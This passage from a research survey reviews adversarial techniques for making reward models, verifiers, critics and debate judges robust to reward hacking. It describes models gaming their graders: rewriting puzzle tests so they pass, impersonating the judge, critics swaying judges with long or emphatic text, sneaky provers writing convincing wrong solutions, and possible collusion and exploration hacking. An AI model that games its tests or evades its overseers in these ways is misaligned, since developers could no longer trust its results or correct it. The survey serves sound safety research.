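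Large disagreement can reveal extreme exploits, but disagreement is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In the simulation, where a bigger reward model supplied the gold reward, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for the starting policy's answers and −0.70 for the attacker's.

The attack also worked on three leading public reward models, with up to 340 billion parameters. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they examined. For the answers with gibberish, a language-model judge agreed only 24% of the time, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that such answers can fool judges too.

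The improved reward model mainly made policy training more stable. In the simulation, policies trained against it reached only a slightly higher peak in gold reward than with ordinary training, but lost much less of it afterwards. With real preference data, training could run for two to three times as many steps before the policy's answers got worse, as judged by other models. The two rounds took about three times the computation of ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers weren't varied enough.

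### Errors that two reward models share

In the simulation, both reward models trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data. Two such models probably share many errors, and the attacker's reward discourages it from exploiting them. Suppose both models add 2 points to any answer that opens with a tidy summary. With λ = 10, a summary adds 2 to the attacker's reward through R₁ and subtracts 20 through R₂, so the attacker learns to leave summaries out, even though a policy trained on R₁ alone would learn to include them.

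Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses answers that every reward model overrates. They found that exploits of one public reward model worked weakly or not at all on the others. But the attacker was rewarded for finding exploits that a second reward model rejected, so this result doesn't show that reward models have few errors in common.

A second reward model with different training data would help, but not if both sets of labels came from people with the same blind spot, such as not knowing Finnish. The second model can also underrate a good answer, in which case Adv-RM may label that answer as an exploit and train the new reward model to make the same mistake. Adversarial Reward Auditing, which let through less gaming than Adv-RM in Beigi and colleagues' tests, relies on existing human comparisons to tell exploits from good answers.

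### Helpful and sneaky provers

When a problem's correct answer is known, a wrong solution that convinces a grader can be identified as an exploit. OpenAI's 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* used such problems, from grade-school math, to train an exploit-seeker alongside a useful model. A single language model, the prover, solved the problems in one of two roles assigned by its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a verifier, and the sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier was a much smaller model, usually pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

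Each round began by training a fresh verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so old tricks stayed in the data. A fresh prover then trained against that verifier in both roles.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler. Early solutions contained several obvious errors. A later one correctly found that there were 1,150 square feet to paint and that a gallon covers 400, but gave the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and overestimated the paint needed by a gallon. The verifier also got better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

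The researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors' accuracy fell. When training included the verifier, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster in later rounds, ending about level with their performance on the untrained model's solutions. Accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

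The researchers also tried using a single prover without roles to find exploits, rewarding it only for the verifier's score. The verifier still became harder to over-optimize, but it improved only some of the time against separately trained sneaky provers. Verifiers trained with the two roles improved more consistently. This is some evidence that a dedicated exploit-seeker helps, though the researchers hadn't tuned every version thoroughly.

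An exploit-seeker can also become too easy to recognise. At the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, but by the last round it did no better than chance. Under a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit the role, the two roles' styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't improve steadily. The researchers suspect that the verifier was learning to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes.

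The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger loss with small open models, 22.3% against 57.0%. When they left the solving to one model and trained another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier, accuracy stayed at 56.9%. They ran no human study, so it is unclear whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. In their version of the original method, the prover wrote its proofs without reasoning first, which may explain part of the loss.

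### Keeping detection out of the reward

All of these methods feed the grader's improved judgement back into some model's reward, which gives that model an incentive to evade the grader. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the reward alone and using detection to decide which of a model's parameters are updated. The team, from Anthropic, Stanford, FAR AI and the research training programme MATS, built on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for confining what a network learns to chosen parameters.

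The new method, GRAFT, adds two small groups of neurons to every layer of a frozen language model, one for behaviour to keep and the other for behaviour to remove. Both are active while the model writes answers in training. If a monitor flags an answer as an exploit, the update changes only the removable group, at double strength to make up for leaving the other group out. Otherwise, it changes both groups. The model also trains on some tasks that offer no exploits, with the removable group switched off, so that it learns to work without that group. The developer deletes the removable group at the end of training, so the exploit-seeker is in effect part of the model until then.

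Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles. The model returned both a solution and the test that would check it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor recognised only tests that accept everything. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped writing such tests, but in about 26% of its answers it removed the test's rule that each number must appear exactly once, which the monitor did not detect. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in up to 38% of answers in ways the monitor could detect. After the deletion, the rate was 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training when tested on a version that made cheating impossible.

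Much of this success probably came from the full model rarely trying other exploits, since it already earned full reward from the detectable one. This helps the finished policy but does not satisfy Search, because the undetected exploits remain in the grader for the next model to find. If the full model does use undetected exploits, those answers earn full reward and update the neurons that the developer keeps.

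GRAFT failed in some smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model. When Ward and colleagues swapped which exploits the monitor could detect in one task, the model still cheated about 60% of the time after the deletion. In a version of another task, the full model cheated so consistently that it never practised the real task, and penalties worked slightly better than GRAFT. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with penalties even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the exploits it could recognise, but they often did worse on the intended task. In most of these small experiments, a fifth of the training answers were also subject to a penalty if flagged, so detection had some effect on the reward.

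The largest test trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, without reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT-trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage, and each method had only one training run. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, so it is still unknown how well GRAFT works with a language model as the monitor.

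### Attackers that had no part in the training

Search concerns later policies, so testing it requires a new attacker. Adv-RM passes a mild version of this test, because the ordinary policies later trained on its reward models were new and took longer to go wrong. The attack itself also stopped working after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence, because each new attacker used the same method and so favored the same kind of errors, those that the reward models don't have in common.

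Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test their reward models against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models and search-ranking models against one kind of attack and tested them on others, including misspellings, word swaps and inserted sentences. The protection often didn't carry over. For example, training against changes to individual words did little to stop attacks that inserted unrelated text. Combining several kinds of attack in training worked better, and policies trained on the resulting reward models did less reward hacking.

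In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) search for exploits without training any model. One language-model agent tries to pass a verifier without doing the task, another rewrites the verifier to block the exploit, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the verifiers, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested them. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to 0%. However, the researchers tested every version of the verifier against the same fixed set of attacks, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the repairs. The attacking agent in the loop was still finding new exploits when they stopped it. The final verifier also rejected every honest attempt until they relaxed it, because they had used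 a single reference solution in place of the third agent. On 77 command-line tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, while that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%.

The OpenAI experiments give the best evidence for Search, because the researchers trained new sneaky provers against each finished verifier, using three different rewards. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, none of these attackers found an exploit in any verifier from the second round onward. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kept succeeding until the fifth and last round. The attackers came from the same family of models as the provers that had supplied the verifier's examples, and the researchers trained each one for at most 8,000 steps.

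## Training a critic or debater against the policy

A critic can help the grader immediately by pointing out a fault in the answer being scored, whereas an exploit-seeker helps only after the developer has retrained the grader on the exploits it found. In this scheme the grader is a language-model judge whose parameters never change. The policy writes an answer, the critic writes an objection, and the judge reads both and gives a verdict. Training rewards the policy when the judge accepts the answer and the critic when the judge rejects it.

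In the translation service, a critic could point out that a letter's second paragraph has no counterpart in the Finnish original. If the judge can check this claim, it can reject the letter without being retrained, even if the letter ends with a sentence that would otherwise earn it full marks.

But the judge now reads text from two models that can gain by misleading it. The policy may get a bad answer accepted, and the critic may get a good one rejected, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the critic can deceive the judge.

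Some deception by the critic does no harm to the policy's training. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. A policy that is right with probability p then earns an average reward of

b + p(a − b)

so its incentive to be right depends on the gap a − b. If an aggressive critic cuts a from 0.9 to 0.6 and b from 0.7 to 0.2, the judge now rejects 40% of correct answers, but the gap has doubled. If the critic can get every answer rejected, a and b are both 0, and the policy earns the same whatever it writes.

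### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the largest test of this scheme, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

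One model played both policy and critic, under different prompts. In each role it reasoned privately and then wrote a response to the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. The policy's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that trained on them directly.

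| Reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

When the policy trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer.

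The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the true-answer peak (2.1 of 4.7 points). That percentage is imprecise because only one run used true answers. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop the judge-only run.

Kenton and colleagues also matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training, and there was no clear cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so a slow cycle could have been hard to see.

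### How the critic hacked the judge

In preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible output, its objections grew much longer, it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training. They stopped it by limiting objections to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic in proportion to any excess. Results were similar at all three limits.

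The limit did not make the critic honest. One prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, because conceding lowered its reward. Some of its objections pointed out steps that the policy had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that used bold text and capitals and demanded that the judge rule against the solution.

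Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's strength to moving second. The critic sees the answer and adapts its objection to it, while the policy has to write a solution that will survive any objection. In a zero-sum game, seeing the opponent's move first never hurts. The two regard this advantage as partly desirable. Developers deploy only the policy's first answer, so they can let the critic make the strongest case regardless of the truth, as a defence lawyer does. The calculation with a and b supports this view as long as correct answers survive the critic more often than wrong ones.

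The word limit restricts good objections as well as tricks. A critic with 100 words can name the line where a proof fails but may not have room to show why. The right limit is also hard to find without knowing the true answers, because a critic that wins too often could be either hacking the judge or facing a bad policy.

When the policy can reply, the critic no longer has the last word. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply didn't help with the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to under 50 words. With a reply, accuracy under this weaker judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a critic and no reply. The debate was poor, because the critic invented quotations and the policy answered with accusations in capitals.

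In another experiment, the researchers gave the critic the true answers during training. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognise more than it could get the judge to accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the critic must also be better at classifying answers than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer.

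A developer with labels can avoid the problem of persuasion by rewarding the critic for accuracy. In the tax-form experiment of Yu and colleagues, the verifier received a reward of 1 for challenging a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one, and 0 otherwise. This reward gave it no incentive to challenge correct entries, but the method requires a correct label for every training entry.

### RLAC: a critic whose claims a validator checks

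RLAC, or reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, replaces the judge's overall verdict with a check of one specific claim. An answer is fully correct if it meets every criterion that applies to it. *RLAC* (2025) starts from the fact that an answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is then

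max over π_g, min over π_c: E[R(s, a, c)]

where the policy π_g writes a, and the critic π_c reads s and a and proposes c. This has the same solution as checking every criterion only if the critic can find a failed criterion whenever there is one.

For biographies, the critic names a claim it expects to be wrong, and a validator called FactScore checks it against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case. The critic can't win with emphatic language, but it can still exploit errors in the validator.

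Both models train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic proposes one criterion for each. An answer that meets its criterion is a winner, a⁺, and one that fails is a loser, a⁻. The policy's update lowers the loss

−log σ(β log[π_g(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)] − β log[π_g(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)])

where π_ref is the reference model, β controls how closely the policy stays to it, and σ converts a number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, and the loser less likely. The critic's update uses the same formula with criteria in place of answers. Its winners are valid criteria that the answer fails, and its losers are criteria that are invalid or that the answer meets.

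For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many validator calls. In code generation, RLAC averaged 53.2% across nine benchmark scores, compared with 52.3% for training on a full set of tests. It ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. These counts of validator calls and tests don't include the computation needed to train and run the critic.

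The critic's mistakes probably helped the policy learn. Even the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged three wrong facts per biography, so a perfect critic would have found an error in most of them and given those a reward of 0. An imperfect critic is more likely to miss every error when there are fewer of them, so better biographies get higher rewards on average.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

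A frozen critic takes less compute and cannot learn to deceive the judge, but the policy may learn to avoid its objections. RLAC tested this on eight-sentence biographies in an ablation with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
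| Validator replaced by random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training against the frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, but the policy achieved this by stating fewer facts. Random labels removed the benefit entirely, so the anchor mattered more than the critic's training. *RLAC* also reports that 81% of the frozen critic's challenges soon targeted correct facts, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's after 16 rounds. *RLAC* interprets this as evidence that the policy learned to evade the frozen critic, though part of the difference may reflect the smaller number of errors left to find.

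In code generation, the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. On the HumanEval benchmark, the policy paired with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of problems and the one paired with the trained critic solved 93.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from optimizing the critic in a 2026 experiment that simulated training by selecting among sampled outputs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 objections to each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers calculated how accurate the policy would be if it gave the best-scoring of several solutions and the critic gave the most damaging of several objections. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered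 accuracy, and adding an unoptimized critic prevented this. Also selecting the critic's objections made almost no difference.

Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't develop a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. This makes it a weak test of how long a frozen critic would stay useful. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs that trained against the judge alone. These results suggest that an untrained critic helps at first and then loses its value, although none of the comparisons is large.

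If the critic has to keep learning, the final judge and critic aren't a robust reward by themselves, because a new policy could learn to evade the frozen critic. A developer would have to train the critic again alongside each new policy, and robustness tests would need to cover that whole procedure.

### When honest debaters should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in 2018. Two debaters break a hard question into smaller claims and pursue only the disputed ones, until a person can judge a single small claim. A false answer must depend on a false claim somewhere, so an honest opponent can lead the judge to it. In theory, if both debaters play optimally, honesty wins and the judge can settle questions far too complex to check directly.

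Optimal play assumes unlimited computation. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Their simplified example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where the factors lie. The judge hears one side claim that every step is sound and the other claim that there must be an error somewhere. An honest but complicated argument can lead to the same exchange.

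Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator can call both claims doubtful, and the prover can't show that either estimate is wrong without knowing where the factors lie. An honest estimator wins on average with computation comparable to its opponent's.

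The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a proof has 100 steps that must all hold and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover a win only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A 2026 revision fixed the error.

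Their result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, because the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for the same class of problems. In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does, and this holds for every question instead of only on average. They expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training.

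Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and the prover says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the prover counted as supporting it don't. A challenger who checks one of those papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If the prover instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one would overturn it, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the challenger win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

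The debate then continues on the chosen paper in the same way. With three levels, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so 293 debates catch it at least 99% of the time. If each paper makes 99 claims, a full check would cover nearly a million claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

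All these theorems assume that the judge rules correctly on the last small claim. The DeepMind judge instead read a whole solution and a free-form objection, and the objection's length could sway it, so the theory does not rule out the failure the researchers saw. The theorems also give little assurance that training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

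Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that before relying on such a guarantee, a developer would have to show that training comes close to the best equilibrium of the whole game and that the judges make few systematic errors. They add that some correct judgments may have no step-by-step argument behind them, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work.

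### Collusion between the players

Debate also fails if the critic deliberately overlooks the policy's faults. Splitting a fixed reward between the two discourages this, because any deal that raises the policy's reward lowers the critic's by the same amount. If the critic sometimes exposes a fault, it earns more, and training reinforces exposing faults. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that training can therefore prevent collusion between models that aren't colluding when training starts. They don't extend this argument to models that are already misaligned, which could collude to fool the judge if a developer made them debate only at deployment.

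*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes having debaters cooperate to help the judge so that they don't fake evidence or overstate their confidence. In training, however, a shared reward for getting answers accepted would remove the critic's reason to expose faults.

The argument from a fixed reward works only if the critic tries exposing faults often enough for training to reinforce it. A capable model might avoid exposing faults to keep training from changing it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They know of no reliable way to rule it out. One of their suggestions is to freeze the policy and keep training the critic, to see whether the policy's reward falls.

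A language model that stands in for human judges could deliberately misrepresent their views to help the policy. Rewarding the critic for winning would not deter this, because the critic can win only by convincing that model.

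## Generators that adapt the training environments

A generator of training environments changes the problems that the policy trains on, whereas a critic helps a judge score answers to problems the developer has supplied. Dennis and colleagues call generating environments in this way unsupervised environment design. Their method, PAIRED, rewards an adversary for building mazes that a second agent, the antagonist, solves better than the policy does.

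### Why a plain adversary builds impossible tasks

The simplest adversary gets a higher reward when the policy does worse. The hypothetical scores below compare that reward with PAIRED's estimate of regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the policy's.

| Maze | Antagonist | Policy | Plain adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
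| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain adversary gets its highest reward from a maze with no route, where the policy can't learn anything. An adversary rewarded for regret gets more from a maze that is hard but solvable.

Dennis and colleagues saw this with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push. They raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the plain adversary drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

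Regret can also keep the difficulty from rising too fast. Suppose the reward is higher for reaching the goal in fewer steps, and the policy fails in two mazes, one short and one long. If the antagonist scores 0.95 in the short maze and 0.7 in the long one, the adversary gets a higher reward for building the short one. It therefore tends to build the easiest maze that the policy can't yet solve.

On two difficult human-designed mazes, policies trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for policies trained with a plain adversary. Policies trained on random mazes never reached the goal.

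### What the theorem guarantees

A minimax-regret policy keeps its worst regret over all environments as small as possible:

min over π, max over θ: U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is an environment, U_θ(π) is policy π's score in it, and π*_θ is the best policy for that environment. Dennis and colleagues prove that the trained policy is minimax-regret at a Nash equilibrium, provided that the adversary and the antagonist jointly play a best response to it. If the two don't coordinate, the proof guarantees only that the policy does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

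A minimax regret policy provably succeeds wherever success is possible, if some policy can do that and the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the spread of scores within either group.

The equilibrium theorem gives no reason to expect training to reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof treats the game as a finite table of payoffs, whereas PAIRED trains neural networks, and they consider convergence unlikely.

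### How a learned adversary fails

The adversary is hard to train. In one maze environment it must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward, and that reward depends on two agents that are still changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two resulting failures.

The adversary settled on a narrow range of designs early, and its mazes became sparser as training went on.

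In a car-racing game, the policy fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. After about two million steps, the adversary's tracks became much simpler. The antagonist still scored well on them and the policy still scored badly, so even simple tracks produced high regret and the adversary had no incentive to build anything else. After five million steps, the policy couldn't drive simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm. High regret therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy can learn from an environment.

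Mediratta and colleagues tried giving all three networks an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. They also tried behaviour cloning, which penalises the policy for acting differently from the antagonist. They tested the resulting policies on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method.

| Method | Average share of trials solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
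| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Robust PLR, the strongest method in this table, uses randomly generated environments instead of training an adversary. In prioritized level replay (PLR), a program generates random environments, called levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, and trains the policy on them. It estimates regret from how far the policy's results exceed the policy's own predictions, counting results below the predictions as zero. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, which quickly makes them more complex.

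In car racing, a version of PAIRED with the entropy bonus and cloning in both directions beat Robust PLR on tracks modelled on real ones. These additions need tuning for each environment, though, and cloning on its own made the maze results worse.

### Stagnation at the highest regret

Reaching the equilibrium can cause a different problem. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a T-shaped maze where the goal is at the left or right end and the agent can't see which. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A policy given the goal's location would score 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains.

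Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal. Their regret can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing T-mazes. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, yet its policy is still a minimax-regret policy. If a developer kept the final generator and trained a new policy with it, that policy wouldn't learn to solve ordinary mazes either.

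Beukman and colleagues refine the objective by solving a series of games. Once the first game reaches equilibrium, their algorithm, ReMiDi, fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. A new adversary then picks from the remaining levels, and the policy can change its behaviour only in situations where it isn't already fixed. They prove that each stage preserves the original guarantee and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. In experiments where some regret could not be removed, ReMiDi did much better than standard methods. The proof assumes that every stage reaches equilibrium, so it doesn't close the gap in PAIRED's theorem.

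### A convergence guarantee and the random baseline

Monette and colleagues prove convergence by simplifying the adversary. Their adversary only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels, and the objective is

min over x, max over y: Σ y_i s_i(x) + αH(y)

where x is the policy's parameters, y_i is the probability of level i, and s_i(x) is the policy's regret on it. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, and α is its weight. The entropy term gives the adversary's problem a single peak, and the adversary learns much faster than the policy.

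The proof shows that at some point in training, the policy comes close to a stationary point of the worst-case objective, where small changes to the policy bring almost no improvement. The final policy may be worse, and the stationary point may be a poor one. The proof also requires a fixed, finite list of levels.

In most of their experiments, Monette and colleagues dropped these conditions to get better results. New levels replaced low-scoring ones in the list, and some versions scored a level by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the policy's success rate. This practical method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

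Monette and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on uniformly random levels was competitive in simple environments but fell behind in complex ones. They add that methods like PLR tend to work best when the policy also trains on some unselected random levels.

A student project at Stanford, *CS224R Final Report*, had a similar result with a language model that proposed number puzzles for a solver. The proposer ended up generating puzzles at a single hard difficulty, and the solver reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% in the project's earlier reinforcement learning run. A stronger bonus for variety raised accuracy to about 51%, which only matched training on uniformly generated puzzles.

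### Environments that contain their own grader

In a maze, the rules determine whether the agent reached the goal. Some generators for language-model agents also write the program that checks each task, as Zong and colleagues report of several computer-use systems. The grader is then part of the environment, and the generator may produce tasks with flawed graders. The following argument is based on the regret formula, not on experimental results.

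Suppose a generator writes coding tasks, and some of their checkers have a leak that lets a program pass without solving the problem.

| Task | Antagonist | Policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | 0.9, honestly | 0.4, honestly | 0.5 |
| Leaky checker, early in training | 1, by exploit | 0.4, honestly | 0.6 |
| Leaky checker, later | 1, by exploit | 1, by exploit | 0 |

Early on, the generator gets more reward from the leaky task, so training makes leaky tasks more common. The policy trains on them and learns the exploit, which raises its score from 0.4 to 1. Regret then falls to 0, the same as on a task that both models solve honestly, so the leak goes unnoticed. The generator can get more reward only by finding a new gap between the two models' scores, which may come from another leak.

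The usual remedies don't stop the policy from learning exploits. Behaviour cloning would train it to copy the antagonist's exploit. PLR has no antagonist, but a policy that stumbles on an exploit does better than it predicted, so PLR replays that task until the policy has learned to expect the reward. The theorem about success is also a problem for the developer, because "success" here means passing the checker, and on a task that no honest program can pass, a policy that succeeds wherever possible has to use the leak.

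If the developer penalises the policy but not the antagonist for exploiting the leak, the antagonist still scores 1 and regret stays at 0.6. The generator then keeps producing environments with that leak, much as the adversary kept choosing T-mazes.

Random audits of both models' answers would remove some of this incentive. If an audit catches a fraction a of exploits and scores them 0, an exploit scores 1 − a on average. Suppose the antagonist could score 0.9 honestly on the leaky task. It does better by honest work once a exceeds 0.1, and the leak then adds nothing to the regret. The policy scores only 0.4 honestly, so it still does better by exploiting the leak until a exceeds 0.6. A developer could also audit the antagonist's answers on high-regret tasks first, but this would miss the leaks that both models already use.

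### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. For one type of task, it writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model must then predict the output without running the code. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so a task solved in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875.

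The proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* equals the best attempt's score minus the average score. PAIRED estimates regret in a similar way, by subtracting the policy's average score from the antagonist's best. In *Absolute Zero*, one model is in effect both policy and antagonist. If one attempt in eight passes by exploiting a leak in the checker and the rest fail, the proposer still earns 0.875. *More* (2026) rewards its proposer by the same rule but guards against one such leak. When the task is to write a function that fits some examples, the solver gets credit only if the function also passes every held-out case.

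Python's answers stay correct however hard the tasks become. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such a check in *R-Zero*, which starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where p is the share of the ten answers that match the label. The reward is highest when exactly half of them do. The solver then trains on questions for which p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

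An ambiguous question can divide the solver's answers just as a hard one does, so the challenger gets the same reward for it. If the solver's most common answer is wrong, training makes that mistake more frequent.

Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy by treating Gemini's answers as correct. They also tested a version in which one model played both roles. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks before training.

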